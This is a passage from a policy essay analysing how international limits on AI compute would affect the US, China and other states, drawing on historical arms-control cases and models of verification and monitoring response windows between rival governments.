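| No limit | 800 | 540 | 1.5:1 | 67.5 | 12:1 |
| Freeze | 100 | 20 | 5:1 | 20 | 5:1 |
| One ceiling of 200 | 200 | 200 | 1:1 | 67.5 | 3:1 |
| Ratio of 5:3 | 200 | 120 | 1.7:1 | 67.5 | 3:1 |

A freeze badly sets back the fast-growing follower, which would otherwise have nearly caught up. It protects the slow-growing follower, though that follower has to give up more than two thirds of the compute it would have had. The fast-growing follower does best under a common ceiling, where it draws level with the leader in just over two years. After three years, the 5:3 ratio has barely held it back, but without a limit it would overtake the leader in the fourth year, so the ratio holds it back more the longer the treaty lasts. The slow-growing follower would take more than four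 years to reach its maximum under either the ceiling or the ratio, and until then those rules would restrain only the leader.

Relative position is zero-sum between two states, so if they agree about the future, any rule that improves one's position worsens the other's. The losing state will accept the rule only if it fears the race enough or receives enough in return. If they disagree about the future, a freeze may look bad to both. Suppose the leader expects the follower to grow slowly, while the follower expects to triple every year. Each then thinks a freeze would weaken its position, although they cannot both be right. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes a similar clash of forecasts before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, Japan's chief of staff gave his own side even odds, and Russia refused to compromise.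 Conversely, a leader afraid of being overtaken and a follower afraid of being left behind could both welcome a freeze.

A follower that doesn't know which path it is on has some reason to refuse a freeze. If position is measured by share of the two states' combined compute, a freeze keeps the follower at 17 per cent. Without a limit, its share would be 40 per cent on the fast path and 8 per cent on the slow one. A freeze therefore lowers its expected share if it gives the fast path more than about a 27 per cent chance. It might refuse even if it thinks it will probably fall further behind, because its share could rise much more than it could fall. A government that feared the slow path more than it hoped for the fast one would be easier to persuade. War on the Rocks (2026), in an analysis of the US-Chinese talks, also predicts that uncertainty about AI's future military advantages will make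 great powers reluctant to accept constraints on developing it.

### The United States and China

The United States leads in compute by a wide margin, though nobody knows exactly how wide. A chart from the bank MUFG, *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), gives the United States 75 per cent of the world total, China 15 per cent, the European Union under 5 per cent and everyone else about 5 per cent. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses customs records and domestic production data and reports that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The ratio of US to Chinese compute is therefore roughly 5:1 or 7:1. China's compute is harder to count, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

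The United States also has the most growth to lose. American AI attracted $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025, more than 23 times the Chinese figure of $12.4 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). That comparison understates Chinese spending because the Chinese government also invests in industries it favours through state guidance funds, a complication noted in CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*. American losses would fall heavily on Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which Epoch AI estimates hold 71 per cent of the world's AI compute.

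How a limit would affect America's position depends on whether China is catching up. Donald Trump has talked as though any restraint would put America's lead at risk. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) quotes him explaining that he had postponed even a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models because the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that. Ferguson himself argues for a détente based on AI arms control.

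China is falling further behind in chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, and Nvidia the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and could be around 1 per cent through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip.

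But China also gets chips from abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. That is roughly a third of all Chinese compute, which implies a total of about two million H100 equivalents. On those figures, Huawei's 2026 output alone would multiply China's stock by about 1.4 in a year, close to the slow-growing follower's rate in the example. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank CFR, considers the possibility that the United States sells China three million H200s in 2026, more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 performs about as many operations a second as an H100, so adding those sales to Huawei's output would nearly triple China's stock in a year, which is the fast-growing follower's rate.

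This calculation is rough, and it leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and further smuggling. But it suggests that Washington has a large influence on which path China is on, and so on how much China would give up in a freeze. Export controls already limit one side. China should find a mutual freeze fairly attractive if it expects the controls to last, but it has a reason to wait if it expects them to loosen.

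The length of the agreement matters too. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of world compute will rise from about 11 per cent to about 15 per cent by 2031. A commenter in the forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* sees a serious chance that China will overtake the United States after 2030. By then China might make its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns, while American developers run short of electricity. Epoch AI also expects China to lack such machines until after 2030, but doesn't predict that it will overtake the United States. If the commenter is right, a freeze that ended in 2030 would protect China, while one that ran from 2030 to 2040, as Plan A does, could hold it back just as it was about to catch up.

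China is much closer to the United States in the quality of its models than in compute. On a ranking built from users' votes, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March 2026, compared with between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Users' votes may miss differences on the hardest tasks. Still, a freeze on capabilities that spring would have left China nearly level, while a freeze on total compute would have left the United States with five or seven times as much as China. Beijing therefore has an interest in limiting capabilities, while Washington has an interest in limiting compute, which is also easier to count.

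China may have less growth to lose from a limit on frontier AI than its ambitions suggest. Kyle I. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and that AGI is not their goal (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). That would fit China's economy, which officially grew by 5 per cent in 2025 while the population shrank for the fourth year running. The country also installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, by CIW's figures. A government short of young workers needs cheap, reliable automation more urgently than it needs superintelligence. China's AI companies also have less revenue to lose, since Epoch AI estimates that the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. However, China's current five-year plan, as quoted by War on the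 Rocks, tells the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". If the government means this, it will want a leading position in technology as well as good robots.

### States further behind

In a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Most other states have no frontier training to stop, but a limit would still affect their prospects of catching up.

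Russia is the hardest to assess. On MUFG's chart it falls within the 5 per cent shared by every state outside the United States, China and the European Union, and no reliable estimate of its own share exists. Western sanctions have barred sales of advanced chips to Russia since 2022, so it has to buy them through intermediaries, and it stopped publishing detailed trade statistics the same year. Its trading partners' records are a poor substitute, because two countries can report very different figures for the same trade. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Russia's economy officially grew by about 1 per cent in 2025, its population is shrinking, and the war in Ukraine takes money and engineers.

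All this makes Russia look like a slow-growing follower, which a freeze would protect while sacrificing little growth. Moscow might still refuse, because signing would formally rank it far below two nuclear rivals, and because it may value the power to obstruct an agreement more than anything its small AI industry could produce. With data this poor, other governments would also struggle to judge what Russia had given up by signing.

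India would lose much more from a freeze. Its population is the world's largest and still growing, and official figures show that its economy grew by more than 7 per cent in the financial year that ended in March 2026. It has little compute and no developer near the frontier. A freeze would hold it at that low level, whereas a common ceiling well above its present stock would not constrain it for years. India has rejected a similar freeze before. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. India called that discriminatory, tested a device in 1974 and has never joined. Because India imports its AI chips, economic growth does not guarantee more compute. Its government could therefore overestimate what it would be giving up, but it would still bargain on its own forecast.

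A Gulf state such as the United Arab Emirates has plenty of money and energy, but it imports its chips, which need American export licences. It also invests in American AI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, co-founded Stargate, a plan to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on data centres in the United States (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). A limit on data centres could therefore reduce the country's growth at home and its returns in America. Its growth prospects are also uncertain. Epoch AI warned in April 2026, during the war in Iran, that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

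The date of a freeze would matter greatly to the Gulf states because so much of their computing capacity is still planned. Voronoi's (2025) ranking presumably includes these unbuilt data centres. It places the Emirates second in the world with the equivalent of more than 23 million H100s, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million for the whole world. Negotiators who froze present levels would have to decide whether a half-finished site counts, and whether a chip in Texas with an owner in Abu Dhabi is American or Emirati.

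A low-income country that imports its AI has almost no competitive position in AI development to lose. Its clinics and businesses rent models from foreign companies, and a frontier limit would deprive them of the better and cheaper models that would have come later. In return, the country would share in any reduction of catastrophic risk without having to close any laboratories. It is more likely to object to reduced access or to a permanent limit. If controls on chips made existing services more expensive, it would be paying more because of a danger it did nothing to create, and a lasting freeze would prevent it from developing an industry that richer countries already have. Its government therefore has grounds to ask for compensation.

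### When the balance of power is moving

A rule that suits both states today may not suit them later, and each knows this when it signs. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In Fearon's model, two states divide something of value in every period, and either can go to war over it. One is rising: its chance of winning a war is p₁ now and will be p₂, which is higher, from the next period on. It would like to promise not to use its later strength to demand a bigger share, but nobody can hold it to that promise. The most it can do is give the declining state everything in the present period. If that is too little, the declining state does better by fighting now, which happens when

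δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is the declining state's cost of war and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to each period compared with the one before. Fearon stresses that this state isn't afraid of being attacked. It fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a simpler condition. If both states care enough about the future, a bargain is sure to fail when the rising state's chance of winning jumps by more than d/(1 − d) from one period to the next, where d is the fraction of what is at stake that war would destroy. If war destroys a tenth, a jump of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys a fifth, the jump must exceed 25 points, and if it destroys half or more, no jump is large enough.

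The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Powell's condition gives some reason to doubt that risk for the United States and China, because a nuclear war would destroy far more than half of what they were fighting over. But a declining state could instead refuse the limit and race while it is still ahead, which would be less destructive than war. Powell treats war as one of several wasteful ways to lock in an advantage, so his condition can be stretched to cover racing. If officials thought that racing would destroy 15 per cent of the value at stake, on average, an expected shift of about 18 points against them would be enough to make them race.

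Under the common ceiling in the earlier example, the leader stops at 200 units while the fast-growing follower climbs from 20 to 200. At the start, the follower would gladly promise to respect the ceiling once it drew level. But the leader has to consider whether the follower would then demand better terms, and may decide to keep its lead instead. This worry is much smaller under a freeze, because the ratio between the two states doesn't change. A fast-growing follower is therefore least willing to sign a freeze, even though it requires the least trust in the future.

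Inspection doesn't solve this problem, because inspectors can report whether a state is obeying the limit this year but not what it will demand in five years. In Fearon's model, the bargain can fail even when the states know everything about each other's strength and motives.

Fearon writes that a rising state may choose to limit the sources of its new strength to give others less reason to attack it. A state that is extending its lead over a slow-growing rival could accept a compute limit for this reason, if it thought the rival might otherwise sabotage its data centres.

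Moving slowly may also help. Powell reports Fearon's later result that two states bargaining over territory never fight if small concessions change their military chances only slightly. By analogy, negotiators could raise a ceiling in small steps, so that no single step changed either side's position much. That depends on each small step in AI capability bringing only a small change in power. If AI becomes decisive at some level, one of the steps will contain a very large shift, and the parties may not know beforehand which one. Powell found that when war has a realistic cost, only a fairly large jump in power makes fighting certain. This makes the problem rarer in ordinary disputes over mountain passes and rivers, but superintelligence, as both its advocates and critics describe it, would be a very large jump.

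### Battleships in fixed ratios

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best-known case of fixed ratios. The United States, Britain and Japan accepted limits on battleship tonnage in the proportion 5:5:3, and France and Italy accepted 1.75 each. According to a U.S. Navy history, the limits were 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan. Other accounts give slightly higher totals in the same proportion.

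Japan joined for reasons that a slow-growing follower would share. Its delegates wanted to "escape the burden of defense that stifles our industry", as quoted in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, also saw that if Japan accepted limits, the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet and would be less of a threat in the Pacific. With its much larger economy, the United States could otherwise have built far more than five ships for every three of Japan's. American and British promises not to add fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands also helped persuade Japan.

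By 1934 the Japanese government wanted one upper limit for all navies instead of ratios. Its ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, proposed this to an American audience in November and said ratios were inappropriate, according to the Press Association's *No Ratios*. On 29 December he gave notice that Japan would leave the treaty. He said Japan was willing to discard half its navy if the United States and Britain accepted a common maximum, according to the Press Association's *Naval Treaty Denounced*. The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, expressed regret in the *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, but acknowledged that any nation has the right not to renew a treaty. The limits ended on 31 December 1936.

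Japan had moved from accepting a ratio to demanding a single ceiling, as one would expect of a follower that no longer thinks it needs protection from being outbuilt. Because the United States had two oceans to cover, equal fleets would have left Japan the stronger power in its own waters. Growth prospects only partly explain Japan's demand. Many Japanese officers had resented the ratio from the start as a mark of inferior rank, and Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and was preparing for further expansion.

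Japan's leaders also misjudged how their country would fare without the limits. Once the limits were gone, American industry outbuilt Japan's, and in 1940 a single act of Congress authorised the US Navy to grow by about 70 per cent. The ratio they gave up had protected Japan by restraining the stronger economy more, as Katō had understood in 1922.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mining onwards. The authority would inspect member states, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator from punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working.

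Soviet diplomats objected that the American plan would preserve the American monopoly. During the transition, the Soviet Union would have to stop work on its first bomb and open its territory to inspectors, while the United States kept its bombs. Even after those bombs were destroyed, American scientists would still know how to build one and Soviet scientists would not. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to reverse the order, so that states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and would negotiate the controls separately. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

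A freeze at 1946 levels would have been a very large sacrifice for the Soviet Union, which was three years from its first bomb. The Americans didn't see it that way, partly because they misjudged how soon the Soviets could build one. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, thought it might take them as long as twenty years. If he had been right, Moscow would have given up far less under the plan than its diplomats believed, and Washington would have given up a long monopoly. Each side could therefore think it was making the larger sacrifice. Stalin had other reasons to refuse, including his dislike of foreign inspectors and the loss of the veto. Historians disagree about whether either government wanted a deal.

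The Soviet complaint about knowledge applies closely to AI. A freeze on training would leave American companies with the most capable models and the experience of having built them. A Chinese negotiator could object, as Gromyko did, that the leader would keep its advantage while the follower promised not to acquire one. Under Plan A, nearly all research would be published, which would reduce this advantage. MIRI's restrictions on research would tend to preserve it, at least while the people who did the work remembered how to do it.

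### If the limit covers only frontier training

Supporters of a limit can reply that the absolute cost need not be large. If governments stopped only the training of more capable models, companies could keep adopting existing ones, which most firms have barely begun to use.

Current compute use gives this reply some support. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier companies, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (May 2026). A rule aimed at a few companies' largest training runs could therefore leave the use of most of the world's AI chips unchanged. But Epoch AI also expects that the top companies may take a much larger share within a few years, and a frontier limit would then affect more of the industry. The effect also depends on where the limit is set. MIRI's ceiling is so low that developers could not train replacements of the same size for some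 existing models, even if the replacements were no more capable.

How much of AI's economic gain survives a limit depends on how much growth frontier progress would have added. Suppose, for illustration, that an economy would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI and by 3 per cent if it only spread existing AI. If continued frontier progress would have raised growth to 4 per cent, then after ten years the limit has preserved about 48 per cent of the extra income that AI would have brought. If frontier progress would have raised growth to 10 per cent, the limit has preserved only about 9 per cent. The reply therefore works best for people who expect superintelligence to be an ordinary technology, and they have the least reason to want a limit. Anyone who wants a limit because superintelligence would transform the world has to admit that the economic gains would also be enormous if it went well.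 They can answer that it is better to postpone those gains with a pause than to lose them permanently in a catastrophe.

The reply also doesn't address relative position. Access to applications such as better accounting software would do little to reassure a government that wants frontier AI so that its rival won't have it first. The reply should therefore persuade India, or a country that imports AI, more easily than the United States, which has the frontier developers and much of the money behind them. China is somewhere in between. If Chan is right about what its policymakers want, a limit that spared applications would leave them most of it. But if they meant the line about commanding heights, they would also care how far behind the United States the limit left them.

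## Monitoring and the time left to answer a breach

Two rival governments could agree on terms that suit them both and still be unable to rely on them, because either could sign, keep training in secret and build an AI system the other cannot match. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies, who have little trust in each other. Each government therefore needs to learn of such a breakout while it can still respond. The response window is the time a complying state has to respond to a breakout before it loses its position.

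In 1989, a US government assessment of how to verify the START treaty separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), applies the same reasoning to a pause in AI development. A rough intelligence report may be enough if it comes early, but even an excellent one is useless if it arrives after the rival has won. Similarly, the less time a state would need to build a bomb, the more often nuclear inspectors have to visit.

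Certainty isn't necessary either. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), says that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. How much proof states demand depends on what they could lose. They agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after negotiators had spent decades solving the problem of verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations unlikely to threaten them seriously. A government that expects superintelligence to be decisive will want at least as much proof as the chemical weapons negotiators did.

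### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest thing to check because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If they lost track of any chips, governments could halt production. China's chip factories would have to accept the same inspections.

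Large data centres are also hard to hide because they draw a lot of power and need cooling equipment that satellites can see. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. MIRI's draft would ban unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100s, a threshold about 600 times smaller. To find sites between those sizes, inspectors would need sales records, electricity data, whistleblowers and spies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking the chips instead of relying on finding rogue data centres.

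Existing chips are harder to track than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but could identify the sites of only 15 per cent. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments with compulsory declarations should do much better. Scott Alexander thinks the two governments would be unable to trace 1.5 per cent of chips, which would be about 300,000 of the current stock. If each were as fast as an H100, and someone could connect them all and run them at half speed, they would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two hours. A project using those same chips would still be far behind in a race against the declared 98.5 per cent. Missing chips are therefore a much bigger problem for a very low ceiling on training than for a plan that only has to prevent a hidden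 project from winning.

Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six ways to check that large AI projects are doing what their owners declared. Some would also help expose undeclared projects.

| Method | What it would do | Main weakness |
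|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Record traces of what each chip runs | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips | Check whether the declared work accounts for the power used | Technical problems remain unsolved |
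| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Use spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

The last three could begin with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the first three until researchers have made substantial progress. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. Harack and colleagues similarly judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. Devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work, whereas new features inside the chips would take years to spread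 as old chips were replaced. The two reports are not fully independent, since Miles Brundage contributed to both. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, also contributed to the Oxford report.

A complete halt is easier to verify than a partial one. If inspectors cannot tell whether a data centre is obeying the rules, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that its operators switch off the relevant chips and that inspectors confirm they stay off. This protects the agreement but loses whatever useful work the chips were doing, so better monitoring would also reduce the growth a state has to give up.

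Algorithms are much harder to monitor than chips, because a researcher can memorize a new method and take it elsewhere. Harack and colleagues think that monitoring all the relevant people is probably infeasible. MIRI's research restrictions depend on doing roughly that, and Scher and colleagues think it is feasible. A state can show inspectors what one research team is doing, but it cannot easily prove that no other team exists. The number of chips is finite, so each one that inspectors account for leaves fewer for a secret project, but there is no equivalent total for ideas.

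Small or scattered computing is the other weak point. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They note that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips and vastly more numerous. Although Koopmanschap and Barten leave such cards out of their analysis, they conclude that finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls. Advanced AI could also help a state to cheat, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to design monitoring that withstands highly capable AI adversaries.

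### How long a halted leader stays ahead

How good monitoring has to be depends on how quickly a state could gain an advantage by cheating. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, both states are advancing at the same speed, and the leader halts. Gan argues that the follower would take more than six months to draw level, because much of its progress comes from learning what the leader already knows, and it has less left to learn as it catches up.

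In the simple version of Gan's model, the time to catch up is

T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG₀/a)

where G₀ is the gap when the leader halts, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the fraction of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. As an example, measure the gap in months of the leader's progress, so that it starts at 6. The follower initially gains 0.8 of a month's progress each month from learning and 0.2 from its own research. When the gap has shrunk to 3, learning brings only 0.4, and the follower has slowed to 0.6. Just before it catches up, it has only its own 0.2. The whole journey takes about 12 months.

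The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan takes both it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, then calculates how much the follower must be learning from the leader for both to be true. In the full model, where research also speeds up over time, the follower must get 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader. Nobody has measured the real share. If the follower learned nothing from the leader and kept pace through its own research, it would catch up in six months.

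Halving the speed of learning in Gan's model lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Plan A would publish nearly all AI research, which would presumably speed up learning and shorten the catch-up time, leaving the leader less time to respond. Openness might still be worthwhile if it helped outsiders notice violations sooner.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

While both states comply, neither improves its AI, so the gap between them stays the same. But they keep installing chips, which they can use to serve customers and do safety research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much research compute makes research twice as fast. If the follower starts cheating two years into the pause, its AI is no more capable than on the first day, but its research runs four times as fast. It needs only 5.74 months to reach the level at which the leader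 paused.

A monitoring system that takes ten months to find a secret project would be fast enough at the start of the pause. A year later it would be too slow, because the follower would then need only 8.61 months to catch up. Inspectors would have to keep getting faster to provide the same protection, and they could not tell this from the visible gap between the two states.

The response window shrinks because compute grows. If an agreement also froze each state's stock of chips, the catch-up time in Gan's model would be longer than 12 months and would not shrink during the pause. Governments that limit capabilities but let hardware grow, as Plan A would, therefore accept a window that shrinks each year in return for more economic growth.

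### Two limits on monitoring

Monitoring has to be good enough to deter a breakout, but both states also have to be willing to pay for it. Gan's example gives each state these payoffs:

| This state's choice | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The numbers come from assumptions about what governments value. Survival is worth 1 and strategic control is worth 4, which the two states share equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each state therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both states advance and get 1.0 each.

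Monitoring changes the choice because a state that cheats gets 3.2 only if its rival fails to find out in time. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and both states get 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the rival would get only 0.6 by continuing to wait.

Let m be the monitoring intensity, meaning the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a state that was cheating. Let w be the response window in months. The chance of exposing a breakout in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cooperation is possible if some value of m satisfies

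ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w ≤ m ≤ (C − R)/η

where C is the payoff from pausing together, T now stands for the payoff from an unanswered breakout, R is the payoff from racing, and η is what each state pays per unit of monitoring. If the two states differ, m has to satisfy the condition for both.

The left side is the lowest monitoring rate that deters cheating. In the example, a state that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if its rival exposes it in time, so a 32 per cent chance of exposure is enough to deter it. With a 12-month window, m has to be about 0.032. At that rate it would take 31 months on average to expose a secret project, but the chance of exposing it within the first year would still be the required 32 per cent.

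The right side is the most monitoring that both states will accept. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each state than racing, and Gan sets η at 27, so neither will agree to a monitoring level m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The monitoring needed to deter a breakout equals this maximum when the response window is 6.89 months. With a shorter window, deterrence requires more monitoring than both states will accept.

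| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Least m that deters | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window for answering a breach falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which both states would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. If it cost half as much, the states could keep cooperating until month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause would remain that the leader would restart before a state that cheated could catch up.

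A slow response also shortens the agreement. If the leader needs one month to restart its programme, the agreement can last until month 14.8 instead of month 18.9. If the leader needs two months, it can last only until month 10.9. Negotiators could gain time by requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. That would make the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both states, so they could keep cooperating until month 25.5.

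### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

Gan presents these dates as illustrations, and they move a lot when the assumptions change. For example, Gan calculates how quickly the follower could catch up, but assumes a fixed 12 months for the follower to answer a breakout by the leader. If that window also shrank as compute grew, the last date could fall to month 12.4.

The follower in the main example is also very weak. Its own research goes only as fast as it would with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute, whereas China has between a fifth and a seventh as much compute as the United States. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In that case, the two states could not start an agreement at the original monitoring cost, but they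 could at half that cost.

Another of Gan's variations, closer to China's position, gives the follower 42 per cent of the leader's research capacity, which on the model's assumptions corresponds to about 18 per cent of the leader's compute. At the start, that follower would need 7.6 months to catch up, and cooperation would last only until month 2.5. This comparison assumes that Beijing could use its chips on a secret project as effectively as the leader uses its own, which would be difficult with inspectors watching. Still, it suggests that month 18.9 is optimistic for the United States and China unless monitoring is cheap. It also means that large sales of American chips to China before an agreement would shorten the time America would have to respond to a breach.

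The example also depends on how dangerous governments think a race would be. In Gan's simulation of the underlying scenario, a race leads to catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, much more often than in the payoffs above, so the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after discovering a breakout. Its threat to restart would therefore be empty, and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research during the pause would eventually lower the risk enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Fear of catastrophe makes states more willing to pause, as Roussel and colleagues' model shows, but too much of it can make them unwilling to punish a cheat.

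If a race carried a 28 per cent risk instead, the threat would work from the start. But cooperation would be worth so much less that, at the original monitoring cost, it would last only until month 0.1.

Monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating may still fail to expose it in time. At the lowest level of monitoring that deters, a state that cheats anyway succeeds about 68 per cent of the time, and few defence ministries would be comfortable with those odds. That level is enough against a rival that calculates as Gan assumes, but not against one that values victory more highly or thinks it is unusually good at hiding. Even the highest level of monitoring that both states would pay for at the start gives only a 49 per cent chance of exposing a breakout in time. Monitoring would have to be about three and a half times cheaper for that chance to reach 90 per cent.

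It is also uncertain what counts as losing. Gan treats the leader as beaten once the follower passes the leader's frozen position. But in the simulation, a leader that waits the full 36 months still reaches the most advanced level first, because its research is so much faster when it resumes. The response window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to attack or coerce the leader.

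The model has only two states and leaves out false alarms. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium however good the monitoring is, so cooperation still requires each government to expect the other to cooperate.

### When inspections help an attacker

Gan considers the resources that monitoring requires, but a government may worry more about what inspectors would learn. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the information a state must reveal to prove compliance can threaten its security. An inspector who visits a military base to count nuclear weapons, for example, may also learn how to attack the base. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime.

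Monitoring AI carries a similar danger. A rival could use a list of every data centre to choose targets for missiles or hacking. Inspectors might copy a trained model or learn how it was built, which would help a state that is behind to catch up. The problem is worst when the information is sensitive and the inspection reveals more than it needs to. It is milder when the rival's spies already know most of what inspectors would see.

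Engineers have proposed several ways to prove compliance without revealing much else. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. The central scheme in the Oxford report works in three steps:

1. While a data centre is running, its equipment produces cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that fix what the data were without revealing them.
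2. The inspected state later sends the data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and checked. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments.
3. The computers run tests to see whether the work obeyed the rules. Both sides have reviewed the tests' code, and only the verdict comes out.

Some existing chips, including the H100, already have the "confidential computing" features that one version of this scheme needs. But each side would have to trust the hardware. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it, so Chinese inspectors could not rule out a hidden function in an Nvidia chip, and American inspectors would have the same problem with a Huawei one. Harack and colleagues therefore favour simpler devices outside the chips, which the two sides could make together in older factories.

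Hiding the location of military chips is harder. Harack and colleagues suggest putting them in sealed shipping containers, which both sides would inspect before the owner moved them to secret locations. The containers would keep sending proof that nobody had tampered with them. A rival might still find one by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and timing when the container's sensors registered it. Shielding and less precise sensors could help, but Harack and colleagues call the whole idea highly speculative. Governments could take a simpler precaution before any agreement exists by building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites.

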